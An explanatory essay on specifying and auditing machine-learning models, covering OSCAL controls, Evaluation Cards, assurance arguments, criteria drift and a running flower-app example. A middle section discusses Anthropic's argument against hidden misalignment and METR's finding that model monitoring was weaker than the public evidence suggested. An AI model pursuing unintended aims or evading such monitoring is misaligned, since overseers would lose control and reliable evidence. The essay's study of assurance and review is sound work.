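Companies that sell cloud software to governments have to show that they meet hundreds of security controls, traditionally in long text documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed OSCAL to replace these documents with structured files. Iorga and Nguyen (2025), in *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL*, compare OSCAL to the shipping container, whose standard size let any port handle any cargo.

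Cilla Ugarte and colleagues chose OSCAL for AI because it already has validation tools and users, and because one file can refer to several sets of rules. A check for bias in training data, for example, could serve as evidence under the EU's AI Act, an international management standard and NIST's own framework for AI risks. They list six types of document:

| Document | Content | Example for a bank's credit model |
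|---|---|---|
| Catalog | a library of controls | limits on bias and error |
| Profile | the controls selected for one setting | those for credit scoring in the EU |
| Component definition | how a product or tool implements controls | the checks in a fairness library |
| Assessment plan | what to test, when and against which criteria | compare age groups before training |
| Assessment results | measured values, times and verdicts | age ratio of 0.286, not satisfied |
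| Plan of action and milestones | repairs for failed controls | reduce the age disparity |

Iorga and Nguyen list a seventh released type, the system security plan, which describes how a whole system implements its controls.

OSCAL had no standard fields for a machine-learning measurement and its limit, so Cilla Ugarte and colleagues added 16.

| Purpose | Fields | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| What to check | `metric_key`, `operator`, `threshold`, `target_type` | `disparate_impact`, `>=`, `0.8`, dataset |
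| When and how | `lifecycle_phase`, `evaluation_method`, `evaluation_window` | training, automated, once per run |
| What happens after a failure | `severity`, `enforcement_mode` | high, block |
| Why the control exists | `risk_id`, `treatment_id`, `policy_id`, `objective_id` | R-042, T-017 |
| Why the limit is acceptable | `threshold_justification`, `risk_acceptance_criteria`, `stakeholder_consultation_ref` | the four-fifths rule |

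The fields in the last row are the most useful addition. MLTE and MLflow can both store a limit of 0.8, but neither has a dedicated field for the reason behind it. Software can only check that such a field is filled in. The study's example justifies a limit for lending with a rule that US agencies wrote for hiring. That may be sensible, but it needs an argument, and an auditor who reads the field can at least ask for one.

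The `enforcement_mode` field resembles the rule that combines compulsory items with judgement. When a control fails, `block` stops the program, `warn` produces an alert and `monitor` only writes to a log. OSCAL tools ignore fields they don't recognise, which lets old and new tools share files. However, an older tool could load a file containing a `block` control and carry on without running the check.

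### From a failed control to a repair

To use the system, a developer adds two commands to a training script. One starts seven probes that collect evidence while the script runs, and the other compares the data or the model's predictions with the policy file. The probes record:

- which library functions the script calls
- hashes of the data and the model's weights
- the software packages installed
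- the computing environment, such as the graphics processor
- the use of hardware
- an estimate of carbon emissions
- whether the checks ran

The hashes partly link the evidence to the model, a link that MLTE leaves to a free-text version number. Collecting the hashes during training also avoids the common problem that evidence gathered later for an audit may describe an older model.

A failed control then leads to a series of linked records:

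1. An observation stores the measured value.
2. A finding marks the control as satisfied or not satisfied.
3. For an unsatisfied control, the software creates a risk record with the measure, value, limit, comparison sign and affected groups.
4. It adds an open item to the plan of action and links it to the risk.

The control also links to the reasons behind it. In the study's example, women receive a favourable outcome at 0.65 times the rate for men, below the minimum of 0.80. A reader can trace the failed control to the planned treatment (reweighting the training data), the risk (gender discrimination in credit approval), the bank's objective of non-discriminatory decisions, and the policy behind that objective.

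The open item shows that somebody has to deal with the failure, but people still have to choose a repair or accept the risk. None of the 16 fields records who accepts the risk. OSCAL's ordinary risk record has a log with a place for each entry's author, so a team could put the name there.

### The credit and medical cases

The credit case uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and five controls.

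| Stage | Control | Limit | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Class imbalance | minimum 0.20 | 0.429 | pass |
| Before training | Gender ratio | minimum 0.80 | 0.818 | pass |
| Before training | Age ratio | minimum 0.50 | 0.286 | fail |
| After training | Accuracy | minimum 0.70 | 0.795 | pass |
| After training | Gender difference | maximum 0.10 | 0.012 | pass |

Class imbalance is the number of bad credit risks (300) divided by the number of good ones (700). The gender ratio conflicts with the study's text. Either version would produce a valid OSCAL file, because validation checks the file's form, not its arithmetic.

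The age ratio means that the age group with the lowest rate of the counted outcome had 28.6% of the highest group's rate. The study doesn't describe the age groups, which matters because small groups produce extreme rates. If two of seven applicants of one age and all applicants of another had the outcome, the ratio would be 2/7, or 0.286. The study also doesn't explain why it accepts a ratio as low as 0.50 for age but requires at least 0.80 for gender, although it proposes a field for recording such reasons.

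The failure produced a risk record and an open item, as designed. It would have stopped the training if the age control had run in `block` mode. The study reports results for a trained model, so the control evidently ran in a less strict mode.

To reduce the gender difference, the developers gave each applicant a weight in training:

*w* = *P*(*g*) · *P*(*y*) / *P*(*g*, *y*)

where *P*(*g*) is the share of applicants of that gender, *P*(*y*) the share with that credit outcome, and *P*(*g*, *y*) the share with both. In the full dataset, 31% of applicants are women, 30% are bad risks and 10.9% are women who are bad risks. Each of these women therefore gets a weight of 0.31 × 0.30 / 0.109, or about 0.85, while men who are bad risks get about 1.08. After weighting, bad risks make up 30% of both groups, so gender no longer helps to predict the outcome.

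The trained model's gender difference was 1.2 percentage points. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues write that it "dropped" to this level, but they don't report the difference without the weights, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The weights did not address age, which the researchers leave to a later round of work.

In the medical case, a published model marks 105 anatomical structures in whole-body CT scans. A hospital might download such a model and still have to show that it works on the hospital's own patients. The policy sets limits on three measures and applies them to patients grouped by age and gender, which gives 37 rows of results.

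One measure is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. If the model marks 100 small cubes of a scan as liver, a doctor marks 120, and both mark 90 of the same cubes, the coefficient is 180/220, or 0.82. Sensitivity is the share of the true structure that the model finds. Specificity is the share of everything else that it leaves unmarked, and it is a weak test for small structures. In a scan of 10 million cubes, a model that wrongly marks 10,000 still has a specificity of 99.9%.

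The study gives none of the 37 values and doesn't report how many passed. The case therefore shows that the software can produce records for a large imaging model, but not whether the model is good enough for patients.

Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, the company that develops the software, and declares this interest. The other three researchers declare none. The code is open source, so outsiders can inspect it. The claim that such files will make audits cheaper still needs independent evidence, because the study didn't measure time or cost and no regulator or auditor took part.

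### When the EU's duties apply

The EU AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Providers of high-risk systems must show that they manage risks, examine data for bias and reach suitable levels of accuracy. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues write that these duties apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

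The study places both of its cases in Annex III. This is right for credit scoring, but the part it cites for the medical case concerns public benefits and services. The National Law Review lists medical devices among the regulated products, so the CT system would have until August 2028.

The study's account of standards is also out of date. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed for this purpose, are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Act had no such standard when the study appeared. According to Digital Policy Alert, EN 18286 became the first on 14 October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how an organisation runs its processes. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues say their software doesn't deal with organisational duties, so the new standard and the OSCAL files overlap little.

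The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated that month. A bank that reports a ratio above 0.80 therefore can't yet cite a harmonised standard to justify 0.80 as the limit.

### Evaluation Cards

A report also has to suit its readers. The garden's data scientist wants to know how the test software resized the pictures, while the director wants to know whether she can trust the result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that presents the same record as a plain-language summary, shown by default, and as a research view that includes the settings. If nobody recorded a model's `temperature`, the research view lists that field as missing, and the summary reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

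The cards combine results in the *Every Eval Ever* format with descriptions of the benchmarks. Each score is placed in a hierarchy of up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a collection, a single benchmark, a part of it and a measure. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is identified as its accuracy on the advanced part of a test called MATH-500, as reported by one company.

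Four signals help readers judge a score:

- **Reproducibility** shows whether basic settings for repeating the test are missing.
- **Completeness** shows how much of a 28-field description of the benchmark exists.
- **Provenance** shows whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and lists known risks of the benchmark.
- **Comparability** flags scores that differ by more than 5% between reporters or setups.

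Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The median benchmark had a completeness of 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 groups with results from more than one organisation, the results differed by more than the threshold.

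These figures describe the collected records, and some of the gaps are probably settings that a paper reported but nobody copied into the database. The comparability signal also doesn't account for chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on two separate sets of 200 examples will differ by more than five percentage points about 8% of the time.

Evaluation Cards include no grades or pass marks, so the garden's report has to add its own requirements. The cards' two views would work well in the report. The director's page could state that the model fails on succulents and that the blur test was too small to be conclusive, and the data scientist's page could give the intervals and settings behind both statements.

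### What passed tests support

Each pass supports a narrow statement, for example that version 1.4 used at most 200 MB on one device. The director wants to rely on a broader one, such as "Visitors can trust the app's identifications." An assurance argument sets out the steps from the narrow statements to the broad one. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects evidence to claims and smaller claims to larger ones.

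A simplified argument for a later version that passes every test might look like this:

```
C1  Visitors can trust the app's identifications
    reasoning: C2, C3 and C4 together support C1
C2  The model is right at least 90% of the time in every section
    evidence: accuracy test, version 1.5
C3  The test photographs resemble visitors' photographs
    evidence: none yet
C4  The requirements cover every mistake that matters
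    assumed
```

Only C2 comes from a pass condition. A list of verdicts would show C2 as a pass and leave out C3 and C4, although C1 depends on them as much as on C2.

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), from the standards body Object Management Group, represents such arguments in machine-readable form. Claims, reasoning and references to evidence are separate, linked objects. Each claim has a status, which can show that its author assumes it, that it still needs support, or that something has defeated it. A link can also mark evidence as counting against a claim. If the team discovers that somebody removed blurred photographs from the test set, a program can follow the links from the accuracy test and list every claim that depends on it. The program can also list claims without support, such as C3. It can't check whether C2, C3 and C4 together establish C1, because the reasoning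 that connects them is written as a sentence, which people have to assess.

UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires developers to maintain an argument of this kind. Developers tie measurements to claims through safety performance indicators, but the standard doesn't prescribe how well a vehicle must perform. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it means a particular claim in the argument is false. For example, a carmaker might claim that its software never loses track of a cyclist for longer than half a second. A single recorded loss of two seconds disproves the claim, even if the car stopped in time and its average detection rate is excellent.

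This is useful because an indicator can test assumptions as well as performance. For C3, the garden could claim that at most 5% of visitors' photographs are blurrier than any in the test set, and measure this share every week. If the share rises to 12% because the garden buys cheaper cameras, C3 is false and C1 loses part of its support, even though the model hasn't changed and still passes its accuracy test.

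### A complete report on an incomplete list

A report can have a result for every requirement and still miss the most important danger because nobody wrote a requirement for it. Foxglove leaves look like comfrey leaves, and people have poisoned themselves by making tea from the wrong plant. A model might be tested on 200 photographs from the herb section, 20 of them of foxglove leaves, and label 12 of those as comfrey but get everything else right. Its accuracy would be 94%, so it would pass, and no other requirement concerns poisonous plants.

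The credit policy has a similar gap, since none of its five controls covers how many bad risks the model detects. Because 70% of the applicants are good risks, a model that approves everybody would reach the minimum accuracy of 0.70 and have no gender difference, but it would be useless to the bank.

Defenders of assurance arguments can reply that no method guarantees a complete list, and that an argument at least makes completeness a claim that people can challenge. For example, a botanist could challenge C4 by asking about foxglove. The team can support C4 with a search of a quality model, reports of past accidents and a review by someone who didn't write the specification.

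Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for a much harder case. Part of it argues, in eight numbered claims, that the company's AI models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, a problem called misalignment. Claim 3, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, has four supporting claims, one of them about experience with earlier models. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", means that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur.

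The reply is good but incomplete. An explicit claim of completeness gives critics something specific to challenge, but the people who make it can support it only with the searches they thought to run. A botanist who has never heard of the tea poisonings would approve C4. Outside reviewers are therefore important, and they need access to the evidence.

### Evidence that readers can't see

METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

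The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful public reader could have checked every step of the published argument, found no fault in the reasoning, and still formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, because the reader had no way to know that the missing examples counted against a claim.

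Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR reports that its conclusions didn't change during the company's checks. But readers still can't examine the withheld examples and have to trust METR's judgement of them.

METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic withheld much more evidence than in the earlier case, redacting most of what METR had found most informative on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the support for them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

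Access also mattered in METR's related *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's table suggests that any machine-readable report could list, for each piece of withheld evidence, the claim it bears on, whether it strengthens or weakens that claim, who has seen it, and why the public can't see it. Sometimes even this would reveal too much, and METR says some redactions were hard to describe without disclosing what they hid. Where possible, the report could also include a hash of the withheld document, so that if the company publishes it years later, readers can confirm that it is the one the reviewers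 saw.

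## Rigour and flexibility when requirements change

Suppose the garden's team agreed on the 90% limit before training any model, and the best version it can build gets about 88% of the succulents right. The team can keep working on the model, cancel the app or lower the limit. Engineers disagree about how free a team should be to change a requirement once it has seen the results.

### The case for fixing requirements first

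Unwritten requirements tend to get lost between teams. In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, most of them outside the largest technology companies. They compared the interviews with 61 related papers and sent the interviewees a draft. All ten who replied generally agreed with it.

Model teams often received some data and a vague goal. The requirements they did get rarely went beyond accuracy and data security. Three participants mentioned a limit on response time, one a limit on memory, and two a requirement on fairness. Teams usually didn't feel responsible for testing these properties if they had received no requirements for them. Some participants traced later integration problems to response time or scalability, which everyone had ignored.

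The researchers spoke to only one person in several of the organisations, and they interviewed few managers and no clients. Their account therefore comes mostly from people who receive requirements, who may not know what others had written down. But it fits the experience of MLTE's developers. Lewis (2024), in *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models*, lists having no requirements "to guide development or test against" among the reasons models don't fit the systems they are meant for.

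There is less evidence that documentation helps with testing. *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024) asked seven practitioners whether documenting requirements, architecture and interfaces mattered for different tasks. All seven agreed at least partly that it mattered for integration and deployment, but for model evaluation only one agreed fully and three partly. The one who agreed fully argued that the team will evaluate the model against the documented requirements. This depends on the requirements having been written down.

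Fixing a limit in advance also stops a team from choosing one to suit the result. If the developers see a score of 88% and only then write "at least 88%", any model would pass. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, for example, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) tested SPADE, a program that writes automatic checks for a language model's outputs, on 100 product descriptions. At first they allowed the checks to reject at most 10% of the good descriptions. SPADE could find no workable set of checks within that limit, so they raised it to 40%. The resulting checks rejected 39%, or about 20 of the 51 good descriptions.

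The change did no harm because they reported it openly and were comparing two programs rather than approving one. In a release report, though, "39%, limit 40%" would look like a narrow but honest pass.

A fixed test is also useful long after the first release. Suppose version 1.4 of the flower model scores 91% and version 1.5 scores 92%, but the team replaced half the test photographs in between. Nobody can tell whether the model improved or the test got easier. If the team keeps the same test, they can rerun it after every change and notice when something that used to work has stopped working. Engineers call this regression testing, and MLTE lists it among the benefits of storing tests with their evidence.

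### The case for leaving them open

A team often can't know in advance what a model will achieve. Nineteen of the people Nahar and colleagues interviewed said this uncertainty made it hard to estimate how long the work would take. One recalled a project manager who wanted to promise a client that the model would produce no false positives.

Thirteen of the 28 organisations built a model first and shaped the product around what it could do. Another 13 started from a product, and two developed both in parallel. The parallel approach seemed to cause fewer problems, because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early, but this evidence comes from only two organisations.

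An early guess can also be too low. If 98% is achievable for roses, a limit of 90% gives the developers no reason to continue once they get to 91%.

Uses and data change too. Nahar and colleagues found that product teams often handed over a single snapshot of data and didn't expect to supply more, while shared data sources changed without warning. In the survey by Lewis and colleagues, one practitioner complained that data collection and testing don't account for how the problem evolves. The garden might build a cactus house or buy new devices, and the old specification would then be out of date. Somebody has to notice such a change before the specification can be updated, but only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their products behaved in use.

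### Criteria drift

People also revise what they want when they see a model's outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading.

They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a language model's outputs and writes several possible checks for each, as Python code or as instructions for an AI grader. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. Nine practitioners who had built products with language models each tried it for up to 40 minutes, thinking aloud. They used it to check a model that picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets.

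Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs they wanted to require this of only most entities. Another participant, who hadn't considered whether the model could list Nike if the tweet contained only "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One person twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

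Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely settle criteria before judging outputs, and they doubt that more time would have changed this. Nine short sessions are weak evidence for such a strong claim. Most participants were also working on a task the researchers had given them, and anyone new to a task will discover what matters as they go. A product owner with years of experience might start with firmer criteria.

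The study also can't show whether the new criteria were better than the old ones. Deciding how to treat hashtags resolves an ambiguity, but changing "all" to "most" means accepting outputs that the same person had just rejected, which may only show that people get used to a model's mistakes. Supporters of fixed requirements worry about this, so criteria drift is also evidence for their view.

In a separate experiment, the researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, which chooses its criteria without human help. On the product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, while both rejected the same share of good outputs. On summaries of 84 medical conversations, both caught 33% of the bad outputs, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. The researchers both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs, so some of its advantage is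 unsurprising.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a chatbot project in which domain experts edited draft criteria, then saw the chatbot's answers beside an AI grader's marks. They found that the grader's ranking sometimes differed from their own assessment. This suggests that drift isn't limited to newcomers, although the developers had asked the experts whether the criteria needed work.

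*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, accepts that criteria should come from looking at outputs but argues that they must also combine into rules that score every output, including the ordinary ones that nobody remarked on. *RubricCraft* (2026) keeps the AI grader fixed and audits the written criteria it receives, reasoning that a good grader will still give wrong marks if its specification is bad.

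*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) offers a way to measure drift in people's standards. The developers of a system that generates research ideas tuned it to people's ratings from a first round, then collected a second round of ratings. They used a set of control ideas as an anchor to distinguish improvements in the ideas from changes in the raters' standards.

The garden could do the same with the highlighted petals, which a botanist found useful in 27 of 30 pictures. Before she judges the next version, she could mark those 30 pictures again, mixed in with the new ones. If she now approves only 22 of the old pictures, her standard has become stricter, and a score of 23 for the new version doesn't mean the model got worse.

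### Specifications as boundary objects

Teams can cooperate without agreeing on everything. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939, where people with different aims contributed to the same collection. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about evolution and habitats. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve Californian wildlife and go on camping trips, trappers wanted payment, and the university wanted to serve the people of the state.

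Star and Griesemer's explanation relies partly on boundary objects, which are things that each group can adapt to its own purposes but that all the groups still recognise as the same thing. They describe four types:

- **Repositories** are ordered collections from which each group takes what it needs, such as the museum itself.
- **Ideal types** are descriptions vague enough to fit many cases, such as the concept of a species.
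- **Coincident boundaries** are shared outlines with different contents. Collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones.
- **Standardized forms** record the same information everywhere. Collectors filled one in for each animal they obtained.

Maffey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they planned to study machine-readable specifications and test results as boundary objects between teams. They hoped to learn how MLTE could enforce some steps and stay flexible about others. The idea is attractive because the garden's director could read the memory requirement as "it works on our devices" and the data scientist could read it as 200 MB, without either needing to learn the other's job.

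Some parts of a specification fit the comparison to boundary objects better than others. According to Star and Griesemer, boundary objects are loosely structured when groups share them and strictly structured when one group uses them. MLTE's Negotiation Card, which describes goals and risks in ordinary language, fits this description better than an executable pass condition, which is strict for everyone.

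On the other hand, Grinnell's forms were strict too. He told collectors exactly how to record where and when they had caught an animal, but didn't require them to agree with his theories. A specification could likewise prescribe a test in detail and let each team have its own reasons for wanting it. But Nahar and colleagues found that model teams usually had to understand the whole product to work out what it needed from them, so a specification without reasons would probably serve a data scientist less well than Grinnell's forms served his collectors.

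Nobody appears to have published the study that Maffey and colleagues planned, or a similar one on machine-learning specifications. MLTE's developers have since published practitioners' feedback on scenarios and a survey about quality attributes. In 2026, Lewis and colleagues still listed a user study within the tool as future work.

The closest evidence comes from a study of ordinary systems engineering, *Boundary Objects and their Use in Agile Systems Engineering* (2019). In it, 17 survey respondents named requirements as boundary objects. But when naming things that stay within one team, nine listed low-level requirements and eight listed test cases, reports or specifications. If machine-learning teams work the same way, the card would be shared between teams and the test suite would stay with the developers. The study also found that people were more motivated to maintain prescriptive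 models than descriptive documents, which is encouraging for executable specifications.

### What each compromise gives up

MLTE addresses the conflict between rigour and flexibility by testing in two phases. In the 2023 design, a team first agrees on accuracy goals and tests the model against them until it exceeds a baseline. The team then negotiates requirements for matters such as robustness and cost, and tests those. Both phases work the same way, but the test suite is expected to be short in the first and extensive in the second.

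According to MLTE's documentation, a team whose model fails a test in the first phase should revisit the Negotiation Card to see whether anything on it needs to change, and then retrain the model. Questioning the requirement before trying to improve the model makes sense if the limit was a guess, but it is risky if the limit came from a fixed constraint, such as a device's memory. The process has no point at which the requirements become final. After the second phase, stakeholders who are unhappy with the results negotiate again and consider, among other things, whether the requirements were realistic.

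Other tools and practices make different trades.

| Compromise | What stays flexible | Check that the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Two phases with renegotiation (MLTE) | any requirement, after early results | that people set the limits without knowing the scores |
| Measurements added later (MLTE) | how to calculate the value | that nobody chose the formula to suit the result |
| Entries left to human judgement (MLTE) | what counts as good enough | that every version faces the same standard |
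| User-defined properties | the vocabulary | that projects mean the same thing by a name |
| Restricted condition language (ease.ml/ci) | the limits, within a short grammar | anything the grammar can't express, such as memory |
| Warnings in place of blocks (OSCAL) | whether to continue after a failure | that a failing model stops |
| Versioned changes with reasons | any requirement, at any time | that a bad change can't take effect |

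Adding measurements later is probably the most dangerous item for the flower app, because a test case can require "accuracy at least 0.9" without defining how to calculate it. With the earlier set of 800 roses and 200 succulents, a developer who had already seen the answers could choose the pooled accuracy of 0.92 over the worst section's 0.80, and the model would pass without any change to the limit.

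Maffey and colleagues designed MLTE so that users could extend every part, including the properties. The current card offers a fixed list of properties, though MLTE's developers have promised that users will be able to edit it. A fixed list makes it easier to compare projects and search for gaps, but it forces a team with an unusual requirement to record it under the closest available property.

The arguments for fixed and open requirements mostly apply to different stages of a project, so they conflict less than they seem to. Developers need freedom to change requirements while they are finding out what a model can do. Readers of the final report need to know that nobody set the limits by looking at the final scores. The garden can meet both needs by keeping the accuracy limit provisional during early testing and fixing it before a final test on photographs the developers haven't used. The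 memory limit doesn't depend on what a model can achieve, so the team can fix it at the start.

Criteria drift is still a problem, since the final test may reveal a kind of mistake that nobody anticipated. The team should then add a requirement and note in the report that it did so after the test.

### A change table for the flower app

When a requirement changes, only some of the stored evidence is still valid. Suppose the team has tested version 1.6 of the flower model, which got 177 of 200 succulents right (88.5%) and used 150 MB of memory.

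| Change | Is the old evidence still usable? | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The accuracy limit drops from 90% to 88% | yes | apply the new limit to the stored values and keep both verdicts |
| The rule changes from pooled accuracy to the worst section | yes, if the team kept every answer | recalculate from the stored answers, or run the test again |
| Photographs from a new cactus house join the test set | only for the old photographs | run the model on the new photographs and recalculate |
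| The developers retrain the model | only for the old model | repeat every measurement |
| The garden buys different devices | partly | measure memory and response time again, and accuracy too if the cameras differ |
| A requirement on poisonous plants joins the list | there may be none | write a new test and collect photographs for it |
| The team drops the blur requirement | yes, but nothing uses it | keep the last result and record the reason |

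Changing a limit takes little work because software can instantly compare earlier test results with the new limit. Retraining takes more work because it can affect any of a model's answers. Repeating only the tests that seem relevant could miss, for example, that a model retrained to recognise cacti has become worse at recognising roses.

A new property needs a new test, but it may not need new data. In the earlier foxglove example, if the team had stored each of the model's answers and not just the overall accuracy, it could write the poisonous-plant test and see the failure without running the model again.

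Human judgements need the same treatment. Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to the way teachers adjust a marking scheme after seeing students' mistakes. A fair teacher then re-marks the earlier papers. If the botanist decides that highlighting the stem no longer counts as useful, she has to look at the old pictures again before anyone compares two versions.

### Lowering a limit after a failure

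Lowering the requirement from 90% to 88% turns version 1.6 from a fail into a pass, although the model is the same. The change might be right if, for example, two botanists independently labelled the same succulent photographs and agreed on only 89% of them. The team would then have reason to consider 90% agreement with one botanist's labels an unreasonable demand, whatever the model had scored. A June deadline for opening the app may justify releasing the model with a known failure, but it has no bearing on what visitors need.

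The director should be able to see the change in either case, because a pass now means less than it appears to. A model that only just meets the new limit gives visitors 12 wrong answers in every 100 instead of 10, a fifth more. Weak models are also more likely to pass. A model with a true accuracy of 86% has about a 6% chance of scoring at least 90% on 200 photographs, and about a 24% chance of scoring at least 88%.

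The team chose the new limit after looking at the old evidence, so that evidence isn't an independent test of it. The 95% Wilson interval for 177 out of 200 is about 83% to 92%, so these photographs don't establish that the model meets even the new, lower limit. The team can get a new verdict by applying the new limit to the old score, but a fresh set of photographs would give a more trustworthy one.

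Repeated concessions on the limit also add up, just as small permitted losses do from one release to the next.

A change record can hold what a later reader needs:

```
requirement: flower-01
change: limit 0.90 -> 0.88
results_already_seen: version 1.6, succulents 0.885
old_verdict: fail
new_verdict: pass
reason: two botanists agree on only 89% of succulents
approved_by: head of visitor services
retest_on_new_photographs: yes, before release
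```

The third line is the most important because it shows whether the team already knew the score when it changed the requirement. Readers will examine the reason for the change more closely if the team did. An empty line means the team made the change before the test, which is ordinary planning.

*An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends that the owners of each document, from the system level down to the component level, approve it and track any changes. MLTE supports part of this, because each set of stored results keeps the limits that applied. A test case also has an optional `note` field, which could hold the reason for a change. But the user guide's example sets the `force` option when it saves evidence, results and reports, so a team that copies it could overwrite an old failing result with a new passing one and have nothing left to compare.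 Saving each set of results under its own name avoids this.

When a team relaxes a rule, it should also check what else the new rule lets through. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes AI graders for an educational product whose developers softened some of the grading rules. Before and after the change, they measured each grader's activation rate on a benchmark (roughly, how often it raised an alarm) and the share of egregious failures it caught. They changed the number of AI judges at the same time, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the softer rules, but taking both measurements is a good idea. Before accepting 88%, the garden could check whether the extra mistakes involve any poisonous plants.

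### Optimising the named metrics

Once a specification names its metrics, developers will work to improve those metrics, perhaps at the expense of what the garden needs. People often call this Goodhart's law. Suppose 80% of visitors' pictures show roses and 20% show succulents, and the model identifies 98% of the roses and 88% of the succulents correctly. It misses the 90% minimum for succulents, so the developers retrain it with far more pictures of succulents. It then identifies 91% of the roses and 90.5% of the succulents correctly.

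The new model passes in both sections, but overall accuracy has fallen from 96% to about 91%, so visitors get more than twice as many wrong answers as before. The developers followed the specification, and nobody cheated.

Defenders of specifications can reply that teams optimise something whether or not anyone writes it down. The model teams that Nahar and colleagues describe often had only a dataset and an instruction to predict something accurately, so they worked on accuracy. In one of these projects, customers were fairly happy with the results but not with how the system looked or worked. A specification that names memory, response time and robustness at least gives developers more than accuracy to work on. This is a good argument for having a specification, but developers may still neglect whatever it leaves out.

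The team could require that no section lose more than two points compared with the previous version, which would have caught the problem with the roses. But this rule would also have blocked a model that the garden might have wanted, one that lost three points on roses and gained 20 on succulents, so each added metric introduces errors of its own.

Another reply is that the garden can publish the property and the limit but hide the test photographs from the developers. If it hid the requirement too, the developers would have to guess what the product needs, as the model teams in the interviews did. Hiding the photographs prevents tuning to particular pictures, but the retrained model would still have passed, because it really was better on succulents.

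The team can also revise a metric when it stops matching its purpose. This is the strongest argument for allowing changes, since a fixed specification would keep rewarding the wrong thing. The garden could compare test results with visitors' complaints each season. If complaints rise while the model meets every requirement, the team has a reason to change the requirements other than wanting a particular model to pass.

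All of these replies assume that someone notices the gap between the metrics and the purpose. A botanist who reads fifty of the model's wrong answers every few months, with no particular metric in mind, has a fair chance of finding the foxglove.
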